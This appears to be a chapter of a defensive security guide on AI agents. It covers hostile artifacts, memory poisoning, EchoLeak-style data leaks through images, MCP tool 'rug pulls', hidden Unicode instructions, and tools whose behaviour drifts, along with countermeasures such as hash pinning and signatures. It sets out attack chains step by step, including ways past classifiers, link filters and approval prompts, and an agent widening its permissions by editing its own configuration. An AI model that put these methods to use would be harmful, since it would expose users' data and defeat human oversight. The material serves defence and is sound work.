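The memory attacks in Red Hat's test cause harm when the agent later reads what it saved. Other output is similarly risky because people and programs outside the sandbox open it, often with far more authority than the worker had.

An artifact is anything the agent produces that outlasts the call that made it. The bug-fixing agent can produce several kinds:

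| Artifact | What opens it later | What a hostile one can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patch or script | The maintainer's machine, the project's build server, everyone who installs the program | Code execution on each of them |
| Configuration file, hook or skill | The agent software, when it starts | Commands outside the sandbox and influence over every later session |
| Text shown to a user | A browser or mail program | Private data, through an address that the display fetches |
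| Memory entry | The planner in a later session | Influence over an unrelated task |
| Message to another agent | A planner with different tools | Use of those tools |

### One channel for files

Many agent systems pass files through a directory that both the worker and the orchestrator can open. Pasquini and colleagues advise against this because one misplaced file can be disastrous, as it was when RedAmon and PentestGPT kept live code or settings there. The worker can also change the directory's contents with little scrutiny, so an attacker could hide malicious code in a script the user expects, then wait for the user to open it on the host.

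Their alternative is a single tool, `upload_artifacts_from_worker(path: str)`, which copies a file into an isolated directory on the orchestrator's side. Inspection, automatic policies and human approval can then come before the orchestrator accepts anything. A complete transfer would have five steps:

1. Request: the planner names a file in the worker.
2. Copy: the orchestrator copies the file to a directory that the worker can't reach and from which nothing loads code or settings.
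3. Inspect: software checks the file's type, size and contents against a policy.
4. Approve: a person examines the file if the policy requires it.
5. Release: the orchestrator moves the approved copy to its destination.

The tool's path argument also needs a contract. If the path leads to a link, copying software that doesn't check for links may follow it to one of the host's own files. The orchestrator should therefore accept only ordinary files and choose the name of each copy itself. The inspection software needs its own sandbox because it has to read hostile files, and a bug in it could give an attacker a new foothold.

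Approval should cover one exact version of a file. The orchestrator can compute a cryptographic hash at approval, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do, and release the file only if the hash still matches. A shared directory doesn't guarantee this, because the worker could replace a file just after somebody checked it.

### Why agents shouldn't write their own configuration

Some files take effect without anyone choosing to open them. Pasquini and colleagues planted a hook in PentestGPT's settings, a command that ran before the first tool call of every later session. The model had no part in running it, so training the model to resist injection would not have helped.

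NVIDIA's other examples include the configuration for a local MCP server, which contains the shell command that starts it, and skills, which can include scripts. Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `.cursorrules` enter the model's context and influence its behaviour for as long as they exist. Many of these files are in the project directory, so a shared repository containing a hostile hook can affect everyone who copies it.

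NVIDIA's team wants software to block every agent write to such files, wherever they are, without giving the user an option to approve it. Only the user may change them, by hand. This is stricter than the team's rule for most other files outside the workspace, which the agent may change with approval. One reason is that hooks and server start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, so an agent allowed to edit these files could escape it. The settings may also include the lists of allowed and forbidden commands, so an agent that can edit them can widen its own permissions.

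An approval prompt would also be a weak safeguard here, because the user would see a small edit to a text file and not the command that would do the harm days later. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when the prompt showed them.

The rule prevents an agent from improving itself by writing new skills, but this may be a small loss. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Agentic Skills*, cite a benchmark in which skills curated in advance raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. Installing skills from strangers instead is unsafe. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace and stole API keys, browser credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

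Blocking writes to files is also not enough if the agent software stores skills elsewhere. RedAmon kept them in a database, and any skill that an attacker added there was active by default and remained after the containers were rebuilt. RedAmon included the skill's description in the prompt that sorted every user request. When a request matched the skill, RedAmon added up to 50 kilobytes of the attacker's instructions to the system prompt.

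### Links and images that leak data

A chat program usually formats the model's answer before showing it, so if the answer contains an image, the browser immediately fetches it from its web address. An attacker who controls the answer can put private data into that address, so that displaying the answer sends the data to the attacker's server. A link can leak data the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

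Willison (2025) notes that researchers had already seen such leaks in a dozen products. These leaks require access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. An agent can send data out even without a tool for sending messages, because the user's browser makes the request that carries the data.

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and files. The research group Aim Labs discovered it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack passed one safeguard after another:

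1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions for Copilot but reads like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's injection classifier misses it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model reads them together.
3. The model writes an answer with an image whose address contains the confidential data. Copilot's filter removes ordinary links but fails to recognise an alternative notation that puts the address at the end of the text.
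4. The browser tries to fetch the image. Its content security policy, a list of sites from which the page may load material, would block the attacker's site. The address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams service on the list, and that service fetches the attacker's address.

The employee doesn't have to click anything and sees at most a broken image. The email also tells Copilot not to mention the email, which makes the source harder to find. In Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Aim Labs calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" and warns that other chatbots and agents may be vulnerable to it.

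Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a public record that includes Microsoft's data, Microsoft classifies the flaw as "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component", which means a failure to make output safe for the program that receives it.

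The details of the fix are less certain. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes the alternative links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work. Cleaning incoming email helps, but an attacker can still ask the model in plain words to write a new link, so the output needs its own control.

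Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. It says it blocks leaks through images deterministically, a measure adopted after a report by another researcher, Johann Rehberger. EchoLeak shows that such guarantees can be narrow. The link filter and the list of permitted sites were both fixed rules, and each failed on a case its designers had not covered.

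The same product had a similar problem a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three flaws that exposed emails, meeting details, private files and login codes after one click on a link. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com page, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it, according to The Next Web. One flaw let an attacker misuse a server to send requests, as EchoLeak had done with the Teams service. According to Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, the company has fully mitigated the problem.

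Willison (2026) describes two more cases. In one, a Microsoft agent could send messages containing external images, which leaked data when the user opened the message. The leaked data could include OneDrive links that download a file without a login, so leaking a short link could expose a whole document. In the other, researchers extracted files from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own API domain, which was on the list of permitted sites.

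A display should therefore load no outside images in an agent's answers and show links as plain text. If a product needs images, its designer should approve complete addresses rather than whole sites, since a permitted site may forward requests or accept uploads. These precautions apply to the bug-fixing agent because a website formats its pull-request descriptions. The orchestrator can remove every link and image from the planner's summary, then use the report number to create its own link to report 212.

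### Memory that outlasts a session

An agent with memory saves facts at the end of one task and reads them during later ones. If a saved fact came from a hostile web page, the planner may read it weeks later among the user's preferences, with no sign of its source. Pasquini and colleagues call this soft persistence, because the model may or may not follow the text. An attacker who alters code or settings gains hard persistence, which doesn't depend on the model.

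Over 60 days, Microsoft security researchers found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories. Most of the prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and some offered health or financial advice.

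These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many changed an assistant's memory. It says that the effect varied between products and that some earlier methods no longer work. But an attempt requires little skill, since free tools generate the buttons.

The buttons also undermine the rule of saving only what the user asks the agent to remember, because the website writes the request that appears in the user's own prompt box. SearchLeak also began with a link that supplied a prompt. Agent software should therefore treat a prompt from a link as untrusted and wait for the user to read and send it.

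Human approval works better for skills than for memory because, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, an agent rarely creates a skill but often writes to memory. They know of no automatic check that can reliably replace a person's judgement, and they suggest sharing as little memory as possible between jobs. Microsoft lets Copilot users view and delete saved memories. This helps with cleanup, but users have to notice the bad entry, and they may mistake a line recommending a particular supplier for a preference they once expressed.

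A designer can also store each entry with its source. If the agent notes something from report 212, the entry should come back as untrusted text in every later session, and the planner should lose the same permissions it would lose on reading the report itself. A simpler option for the bug-fixing agent is to have the orchestrator erase the agent's memory after each report, while the maintainer keeps a short file of project notes by hand. The agent then has to spend time rediscovering anything missing from the notes, but a stranger's text can't carry over into the next job.

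### Messages to other agents and to people

Jing and colleagues argue in their survey that when several agents share a job, one agent's message should never become an unverified command for another. They describe Prompt Infection, an attack in which one compromised agent passes hostile instructions to others. In another attack, CORBA, a message spreads through a network of agents and blocks useful work. Trojan Hippo poisons a shared memory so that an attacker can steal data later.

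Cheng and Tsao's figure of 63.7%, the share of summaries that still carried part of an injection, gives a starting point for estimating the spread. If p is the chance that an injection survives in a message and each agent sends messages to k others, then one compromised agent exposes on average

R = k × p

further agents. With p = 0.637 and a simple chain of agents (k = 1), about 26% of injections would survive three handoffs. If each agent writes to two others, R is about 1.27, and the number of exposed agents grows at each step.

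This is only a rough illustration, because the chance that injected text survives may change from one handoff to the next, and an exposed agent doesn't necessarily obey it. But an attacker could raise that chance by writing text specifically to survive summaries. The formula also suggests that a designer can limit the spread by reducing the number of agents that receive each message, or by restricting messages to typed values that can't hold an injection.

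Willison treats everything a model writes after reading potentially hostile text as under the attacker's control. When agents do exchange free text, each message should therefore carry the least trusted information-flow label of anything its sender has read, even if the sender rewrote what it read in its own words. The receiving agent takes on that label when it reads the message. Otherwise, an attacker could gain authority by having one agent repeat hostile text to another.

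Careless formatting can lose the label that marks text as tool output. STRIX, a security-testing agent, marked tool results with its own text tags. Code in the worker could print the closing tag and keep writing, and the model would receive the rest as the user's words. Pasquini and colleagues trace the problem to STRIX's use of this home-made format instead of the structured tool interface that model providers offer.

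*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which Willison discusses, describes a safer way for an agent to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounting department. A separate subagent reads each file and returns only true or false. A hostile file can cause its own inclusion, but it can't change the recipient or the verdict on another file. The accounting department still receives the hostile file, so it must remain untrusted.

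Messages to people need similar care. Microsoft warns that a compromised agent could send phishing links to the user's colleagues. Because the messages would come from the user's real account, they would pass the usual checks for forged email. In Outlook, Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to approve and send it.

### From the worker to merged code

A patch is harder to control than a setting or an image because the maintainer wants the code to run. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly leaves out manipulated output from AI tools and treats it as the user's responsibility. For the fix to report 212, the maintainer could divide that responsibility as follows:

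1. The planner asks to transfer the patch. The orchestrator accepts a diff, which is a text file listing the changed lines, and leaves the rest of the worker's directory behind. That directory may contain hooks that version-control software would run.
2. Ordinary code checks which files the diff changes. It accepts source and test files but rejects agent settings, skills, build scripts and instructions for the build server.
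3. The orchestrator applies the diff to a clean copy in a new worker and runs the project's original tests as well as any new ones. It ignores the first worker's test results, because hostile code could have faked them.
4. A scanner looks for passwords, known types of security flaw and calls to unfamiliar services.
5. The orchestrator opens the pull request and notes that the patch derives from a stranger's report. Many projects have a build server that runs each proposed change automatically, so that server also needs a sandbox without secrets.
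6. The maintainer compares the diff with the report and merges exactly the version reviewed. Any later change to the patch requires a new review.

The agent has no token that lets it merge, so it can't skip the last step. After the merge, the patch runs with the permissions of each person who uses the program.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on files | Changes to settings, hooks and build scripts | Hostile code in a permitted source file |
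| Tests | Broken behaviour that a test covers | Anything the tests don't exercise, and faults that a hostile new test treats as correct |
| Scanning | Exposed secrets and familiar patterns of unsafe code | New kinds of flaw, and faults spread across several harmless-looking lines |
| Human review | Changes that don't fit the report, and requests that make no sense for the project | Subtle faults, especially in a long patch or at the end of a long day |

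Passing a project's tests is weak evidence that a patch is safe. In a study by Trad and colleagues, about half of the misleading bug reports led to patches that passed the tests but contained a security hole. Even their combined checks on reports and patches were right only 65.9% of the time.

Reading the code has limits too. One program in the agent-phishing experiments checked the size of its input in three ways. Each check was correct on its own, but the program never applied them together, so a specially made data file could take control. The program contained no malicious commands for an inspector to find. The models examined such programs and ran them anyway, but they also had a strong reason to run them, since their task seemed to depend on it.

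None of these experiments measured how often a human maintainer would notice a hole in an agent's patch. A maintainer knows what the project is for and, unlike a scanner, may ask why a crash fix needs to start another program. But the decline in attention among Anthropic's testers suggests that this advantage shrinks as the maintainer approves more patches. The orchestrator can help by limiting the size of each patch and requiring a second reviewer for changes to login, permission or input-checking code.

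Some hostile patches will still get through. If the orchestrator has recorded the source of every artifact, a maintainer who later finds that report 212 was an attack can trace and remove every patch, memory entry and message that came from it.

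## Tools whose definitions change after approval

The maintainer reviews every patch before merging it but may look at a tool only once, when first allowing the agent to use it. The tool's server can later replace the tool's description or schema. The change may be a legitimate update or an attack, and either way the new text goes into the planner's context.

### How a client learns about its tools

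Under the revision of the Model Context Protocol dated 28 July 2026, a client gets its tools as follows:

1. The server declares that it offers tools and whether it will announce changes to them.
2. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns the definitions and a time in milliseconds for which the client may reuse them.
3. If the client wants to hear about changes, it opens a long-lived stream with `subscriptions/listen` and asks for notifications about the tool list.
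4. When the list changes, the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed` on that stream.
5. The client discards its stored copy and sends `tools/list` again.

Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the stream among the changes in this revision, which also removed sessions and the opening handshake. A client that never opens the stream receives no notifications, because the protocol forbids servers from sending any that the client hasn't requested.

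Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, part of the documentation for its TypeScript software kit, has an example in which a server registers a tool, changes its description to "Run the weekly report and email it" and then disables it. A user would probably want to know about the emailing, but all three events produce the same notification, which contains no definitions and doesn't identify the tool that changed. In Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes*, the sample client responds by fetching the new list and printing the number of tools, which stays the same when only a description has changed.

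### What the protocol requires after a change

The specification distinguishes requirements ("must"), recommendations ("should") and permissions ("may"). These are the rules that matter most when a definition changes:

| Who | Strength | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Must | Answer `tools/list` with the tools currently available to that client |
| Server | May | Change the list over time, even before the client's stored copy expires |
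| Server | Should | Notify subscribed clients of a change, if it declared that it would |
| Server | Must not | Vary the list between connections, or as a side effect of other requests |
| Client | Must | Distrust a tool's annotations (optional hints about its behaviour) unless the server is trusted |
| Client | Should | Make clear which tools the model can use, and ask the user to confirm operations |

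These rules neither require nor recommend that a client renew the user's approval when a definition changes. The client's recommended duties only partly make up for this. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before each call, and under the March 2025 revision, which Glama (2025) reproduces, hosts were to get explicit consent before invoking any tool. But showing the user a call's arguments doesn't reveal that the tool's description has changed since the user approved it.

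An honest server will obey the ban on varying the list between connections, but a client can't check whether a server complies because it can't see what other clients receive. A dishonest server could therefore still show one definition to a reviewer and another to a victim. The rule also lets a server vary the list according to the caller's credentials, so two users can legitimately see different tools.

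### The rug pull

Security researchers call the resulting attack a rug pull. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, define it as a malicious change to a tool's functions, data access or permissions after the user has approved it. In some rug pulls only the server's code changes, which a check on definitions can't detect. When the definition changes, the attack on the bug-fixing agent would go like this:

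1. On Monday, the tracker's server describes a tool that returns the text of one bug report, and the maintainer approves it.
2. On Thursday, the server returns a tool with the same name and a longer description. The extra text tells the model to pass some private file to another tool.
3. The client recognises the name and treats the tool as approved.
4. The planner reads the new description with the rest of its context and may follow it.

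The attacker could be the server's owner or someone who has taken over the server. The attack can work even if the planner never calls the changed tool, because the tool's description can include instructions for using other tools. In one test case from *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026), a unit converter's description contained an instruction for the model to send the attacker a copy of every email.

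Rashidi built a hostile server to test eight techniques, including a rug pull on a tool that lists files. With all eight, the attacker's text reached the point where a client passes it to the model, and the protocol never required renewed approval. The results were the same with three Python libraries for building servers, although Rashidi counts 32 matching outcomes and eight techniques on three libraries would give 24. The libraries aren't fully independent, because two belong to the same official software kit and the third uses that kit's message types.

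The experiment measured delivery and did not test whether models act on the text, so it gives no attack success rate. It also used the older protocol with the opening handshake, but this barely affects the finding on renewed approval, because the July 2026 rules don't require renewed approval either.

It is much less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes rug pulls among 38 threats to the protocol, all of them demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use. It also mentions community reports of poisoned tool descriptions in two public registries, Smithery and Glama. But it doesn't give the share of servers that turn hostile, and Rashidi's design couldn't estimate it.

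Clients also differ in how quickly they pick up a new definition. Sørnes and Zubiaga explain in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification* that the code editor Zed reloads its tools automatically when it receives the notification, so users don't have to restart a server. According to *MCP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, Cursor's command-line agent ignores the notification until the user restarts the session. Ignoring it delays a rug pull but doesn't prevent one, since the next session loads whatever the server then offers.

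### A replaced configuration in Cursor

In 2025, the security company Check Point discovered a related flaw in the Cursor editor, CVE-2025-54136. It involved the project file that lists MCP servers, where each local server's entry has a name and a start-up command.

An attacker with write access to the repository could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command while keeping the entry's name. Cursor attached the approval to the name, so it would run the new command on the colleague's machine without asking again. The flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4. From version 1.3, Cursor asks for approval when an entry changes.

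Here the attacker replaced the command that starts a server rather than a description that the server sent. The mistake was the same, but the consequences were worse because the command ran without the attacker having to mislead a model. A client should therefore treat the command, its arguments and its environment settings as part of what the user approved.

A stranger couldn't have made this change directly by filing a bug report, but could have made it through a pull request if the maintainer had merged the request without noticing the edit to the configuration file.

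### When the user and the model see different text

Asking the user to approve tools again helps only if the user sees what the model will read. A client's approval window typically shows the tools' names and sometimes their descriptions. Separate code places the full definitions in the model's context, and the protocol doesn't require the two versions to match.

Rashidi shows how an attacker can use this gap. Unicode's TAG block contains characters that common fonts don't draw, so a program displays nothing for them. The model still receives them because its tokenizer doesn't use fonts. In Rashidi's test, the approval view showed only "Formats code neatly." while the raw definition also contained hidden instructions.

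| Technique | Passed a keyword filter | Absent from the approval view |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the description | No | No |
| Description that changes how another tool is used | No | No |
| Instructions in hidden characters | Yes | Yes |
| Request for secrets in a parameter's description | Yes | No |
| Dangerous default value in the schema | Yes | No |
| Copy of a trusted tool's name | Yes | No |
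| Instructions in an error message | No | No |
| Description changed after approval | No | No |

The filter flagged text that combined a commanding phrase with a sensitive term such as "password". It flagged none of 25 ordinary descriptions. A user who saw the new description would have seen the rug pull in the last row, but the client wasn't required to show that description.

Rashidi simulated the approval view by removing invisible characters and did not audit any product. A client that shows a placeholder for each unknown character, as web browsers do, would expose the hidden text. Rashidi knows of no mainstream MCP client that does this. A client could also refuse any definition that contains invisible characters.

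Another reason to show descriptions as plain text in the approval window is that a hostile definition able to run code there could change what the user sees. Rashidi cites CVE-2025-58357, a flaw that let compromised servers inject active content into the chat page of 5ire, a desktop client.

### Pinning a definition

A client can detect a changed definition as the orchestrator detects a changed file, by storing a hash of the approved version. Rashidi recommends this method, known as pinning, and package managers already do it for the libraries that a program depends on. It takes six steps:

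1. Put the definition in canonical form, so that two copies with the same content produce the same bytes. For JSON, this means sorting the fields by name, removing unnecessary spaces and using a fixed text encoding.
2. Compute a hash of the result, h = H(C(d)), where d is the definition, C produces the canonical form and H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256.
3. Show the user the full definition. If the user approves it, store h and the canonical copy with the approval.
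4. Whenever the server sends its list again, compute h′ = H(C(d′)) for the new definition d′, before the model reads it.
5. If h′ = h, keep using the tool. The chance that a different definition has the same SHA-256 hash is negligible.
6. If h′ ≠ h, suspend the tool and show the user the difference between the stored copy and the new one.

The canonical form has to preserve everything that might influence the model. The client shouldn't delete unusual characters before it computes the hash, because it would then miss a change made entirely in hidden characters. The hash has to cover the whole schema, including default values and parameter descriptions, since two of Rashidi's techniques use those fields. If the schema refers to text stored elsewhere, the client should include that text in the hash or reject the reference.

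After the check, the client should give the model the same canonical copy that it hashed. If the client checks one version and uses another, an attacker can exploit the difference, as with tool calls.

Suspending a tool means refusing calls to it and removing its definition from the planner's context. If the unit converter's altered definition stayed there, it could still influence how the planner sends email.

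The client also has to store each hash under an identifier that no other tool shares. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, and according to the Model Context Protocol, the name a server gives itself may not be unique either. The client should therefore combine the tool's name with the server address or start-up command that the user configured. If a second server offers its own `read_report`, the client then treats it as a new tool that needs its own approval.

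A server can send a long tool list in several pages. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets each page expire at a different time, so a client may hold a mixture of old and new pages. Hashing each tool separately avoids false alarms when tools move from one page to another.

Checking every tool list on arrival catches changes that a hostile server makes without sending a notification. It also catches changes made before the expiry time, which Model Context Protocol describes as an estimate. Computing the hash for this check takes far less time than a single response from the model.

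Pinning a tool's definition preserves whatever version the user first approved, including any hidden instructions in its description. The first approval therefore needs the most careful review.

### A new optional parameter

Suppose the maintainer approved this definition on Monday:

```json
{
  "name": "read_report",
  "description": "Return the text of one bug report.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
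    "properties": {
      "report_number": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
    },
    "required": ["report_number"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

On Thursday, the server returns the same definition with one more entry under `properties`:

```json
"context": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Text from the current task, used to find related reports."
}
```

The name, main description and list of required fields haven't changed. Every call that worked on Monday still works, so the project's automated tests would pass. A developer might well describe this as a minor update.

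The change is significant for the maintainer because the tool could previously receive only a number and can now receive any text the planner sends. To be helpful, the planner may include private source code or an error log that contains a password. The maintainer can't tell from the parameter's wording whether it is part of a useful search feature or a way to collect secrets.

The new hash doesn't match the stored one, so the client removes the tool from the planner's context. It should then tell the maintainer in plain words that the tool can now receive free text from the current task, and show the exact addition underneath. The maintainer has three choices:

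- Approve the new definition, and the client stores its hash.
- Keep the old definition. The planner continues to see Monday's version, and the orchestrator rejects any call with a `context` argument.
- Remove the tool.

Keeping the old definition is the best choice here because the bug-fixing agent already knows which report it needs. That choice works only while the new parameter is optional. If the server starts to require it, Monday's calls will fail and the maintainer will have to approve the new version or stop using the tool.

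Rashidi tested a more blatant version, in which a parameter's description called for the whole conversation, including any credentials. The test program, rather than a model, made the call with a fake key, which then appeared in the server's log. This shows that credentials can reach the server this way, but not how often a model would send them.

### Signed definitions in ETDI

A hash tells the client that a definition has changed but doesn't identify who changed it. ETDI (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed as an extension to the protocol, adds a digital signature for this purpose:

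1. The tool's provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which clients obtain from a source they trust.
2. The provider writes a definition that includes the schemas, a version number and the permissions the tool needs, then signs all of it with the private key.
3. The client checks the signature with the public key. It can hide, flag or block a tool whose signature is missing or invalid.
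4. The user approves the tool, and the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
5. If the provider releases a new version, the client asks the user again. It also asks again if the content has changed under an old version number, which it logs as tampering.

Another form of ETDI uses OAuth, a common standard for granting one program limited access to another. A trusted identity provider issues a signed token that lists the tool's name, version and authorised scopes, such as permission to read a calendar. If the tool later requests a scope outside the token, the client can refuse. The identity provider can also revoke the token after a compromise, which it can't do with a hash stored on a user's machine.

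In one place, Bhatt and colleagues require a new version for any change to a tool's definition. Elsewhere they require one for changes to "security-relevant aspects", such as permissions and the schema. A client that followed the looser rule might miss Rashidi's rug pull, which changed only the description.

An attacker who controls the server could also offer an earlier definition that the provider signed, perhaps one the provider withdrew because of a flaw. ETDI's sample code logs a warning and accepts the older version, with a comment that leaves the policy to the developer. A safer client would refuse older versions unless the user asked for one.

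The evidence for ETDI is thin. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible, but their paper doesn't report how many attacks ETDI blocks, how much it slows a client or how often it interrupts users. They acknowledge that providers would have to manage keys and that the scheme needs wide adoption to be useful. Shen and colleagues also recommend signing as a response to rug pulls, and note that the protocol doesn't require checks of a server's identity or the integrity of its content.

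### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a tool definition proves that somebody with the private key signed those exact bytes. It doesn't prove that the description is true, that the provider is honest or that the server runs the code described. Rashidi points out that a signed definition can also contain hidden text, because a provider can sign invisible characters like any others.

| Situation | Pinned hash | Signature check |
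|---|---|---|
| An attacker takes over the server without the signing key and changes the definition | Detects the change | Rejects the new definition |
| The provider signs a hostile update | Detects the change | Accepts it |
| The definition is harmful from the start | No protection | Identifies the signer but accepts the definition |
| An impostor copies a trusted tool's description | No protection at first approval | Rejects it if the client knows which provider to expect |
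| The server's code changes and its definition doesn't | No protection | No protection |

The second row is the classic rug pull, which the signature does not stop. ETDI protects against it by comparing versions and asking the user to approve the tool again, which a client can do with hashes alone. A maintainer could therefore adopt pinning now, without waiting for tool providers to agree on a signing system. Signatures are most useful against impostors and hijacked servers.

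### Honest updates

Most definition changes are probably legitimate. Developers fix unclear descriptions, add features and correct schemas, and a client that pins definitions interrupts the user with an approval request for each change. If users approve these requests without reading them, as many do with other permission prompts, a rug pull still succeeds.

The number of prompts depends on how the client groups them. Suppose an agent has 60 tools from six servers, and each definition changes twice a year. A separate prompt for each change would interrupt the user about ten times a month. If each server releases its changes together and the client shows one prompt per release, the average falls to one a month.

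A client could also accept some changes automatically. If an update only lowers a numeric maximum or removes an optional parameter, and all text stays the same, software can verify that the new schema permits fewer calls than the old one. It can't verify a reworded description this way. Mobile phones require the user's approval again only when an app requests new permissions, but that rule would be too lax for tools, because a tool's description influences the model even if its permissions stay the same.

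In an organisation, one qualified person could review each update and distribute the approved hash to everybody's agents. The other users would see few prompts, and the reviewer would have time to read the differences properly. But useful updates would arrive later, and a mistake by the reviewer would affect everyone.

Agents that work unattended need a plan for suspended tools. If the tracker's definition changes after the agent has fetched report 212, the agent can finish the fix without the tracker. If the pull-request tool changes, the orchestrator can save the patch and wait for the maintainer. The maintainer loses a few hours at most, which is much less serious than letting an unreviewed description steer an agent that can propose code.

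## Tools whose behaviour changes while their definitions stay the same

Pinning a definition detects changes to a tool's name, description and schema. It doesn't detect changes to the server's code, its libraries or the services it relies on, which a client of a remote server never sees because it receives only definitions and results.

The tracker tool's definition promises to return the text of one bug report. The server can keep that promise in writing and still return an altered report, an empty one, or one with added instructions for the planner. Such a behaviour change can have several causes:

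| Cause | What might happen to the tracker tool |
|---|---|
| Malicious update | The server's owner installs new code that alters reports or copies data |
| Compromised dependency or endpoint | The owner is honest, but an attacker takes over a library the server uses or the machine it runs on |
| Honest drift or outage | A new release formats reports differently, or the server stops responding |
| A change in the world | The server works perfectly, but somebody edits or closes report 212 after the agent has read it |

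A client usually can't tell a malicious owner from a hijacked server, and it should stop using the tool in either case. Distinguishing an attack from an outage matters more, because an agent that treated every timeout as an attack would rarely finish a job.

### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, the publisher of postmark-mcp, a JavaScript package on the public registry npm, released a malicious update. The package was a server that let AI assistants send email through the mail-delivery service Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the publisher had copied the code from Postmark's own repository and used the same name. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's server, and Koi reports that nothing else changed.

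Postmark confirms that the package impersonated the company and that version 1.0.16 contained a back door. The company says it was not involved in the package and had not published its own server on npm. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the hostile version to 17 September. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) dates the disclosure to 26 September, nine days later.

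The number of victims is much less certain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. ThaiCERT puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643. If that is right, the weekly figure can't have held for long, and some of those downloads may have been harmless versions. Koi also sells software that screens packages, so it has an interest in the threat looking large.

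Pinning the tool's definition would not have helped, because the attacker changed only the code. But the package ran on the user's machine, so the user could have stayed on version 1.0.15 by pinning the version or hashing the files. No client can do this with a remote server. Restricting the package's network access would probably have failed too, since a blind copy leaves through the same mail service that the tool needs to reach. The tool's results looked normal because the intended emails arrived. Evidence of the copying was in the mail logs, which Postmark advised users to check.

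### A server that waits

The attack on postmark-mcp users at least came with a new version number. A remote server can turn hostile in the middle of a job. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, studied servers that count calls and change at a chosen number N. If r is the honest result of call number t, the server returns

r if t < N, and A(r) if t ≥ N,

where A is whatever alteration the attacker wants. Tests before approval see only honest results unless they happen to reach call N.

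The researchers describe nine variants. Some remove information, for example by returning an empty list or deleting the labels that mark data as private. Some keep every field valid but falsify the content, for example by changing "pass" to "fail" or returning real data about the wrong company. Others are designed to get the agent to hand over secrets that the tool doesn't need.

These attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on average. A monitor called SHIELD reduced this to 42.7% by learning what a server's results look like during its honest phase and comparing later results with them. SHIELD's remaining failures aren't surprising, since a false "fail" result can look just like a true one from the week before.

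*MCPShield* (2026) describes a monitor in which a model periodically compares a server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and scores the drift from 1 to 5. The model is told that a change alone isn't malicious, and the client rejects the server only if the score exceeds a threshold. This should reduce false alarms after legitimate updates, but it leaves the decision to a model that may be reading text supplied by the suspect server.

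### Comparing a tool with its own past

A client can also test a tool directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, propose a procedure with four steps:

1. When the user approves a tool, software generates inputs that fit the schema, calls the tool with them and stores the responses. It leaves out fields such as timestamps that differ every time.
2. Before a later use, the software secretly picks some of those inputs and calls the tool again.
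3. It scores how much each new response differs from the stored one, from 0 for identical to 1, and takes the average.
4. If the average is above a threshold, the client refuses to use the tool.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often real tools change by repeatedly testing 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, with the version numbers fixed. Seven tools stopped matching their recorded responses, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. A client that treated every such change as an attack would have suspended about one tool in eight during that period.

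In a test with a working agent, altered tools tainted 15 of 16 tasks, and ProbeID reduced this to nine. The agent completed as many tasks with ProbeID as without it, so an operator who measured only completed tasks would not have noticed the harm.

How well ProbeID works depends on whether the test inputs trigger the changed behaviour. With 32 random inputs and an exact comparison, it accepted altered tools in 0.6% of checks when at least one stored input could reveal the change. For two other altered tools, no stored input could reveal the change, and ProbeID accepted them every time. It never rejected an unchanged tool in this test.

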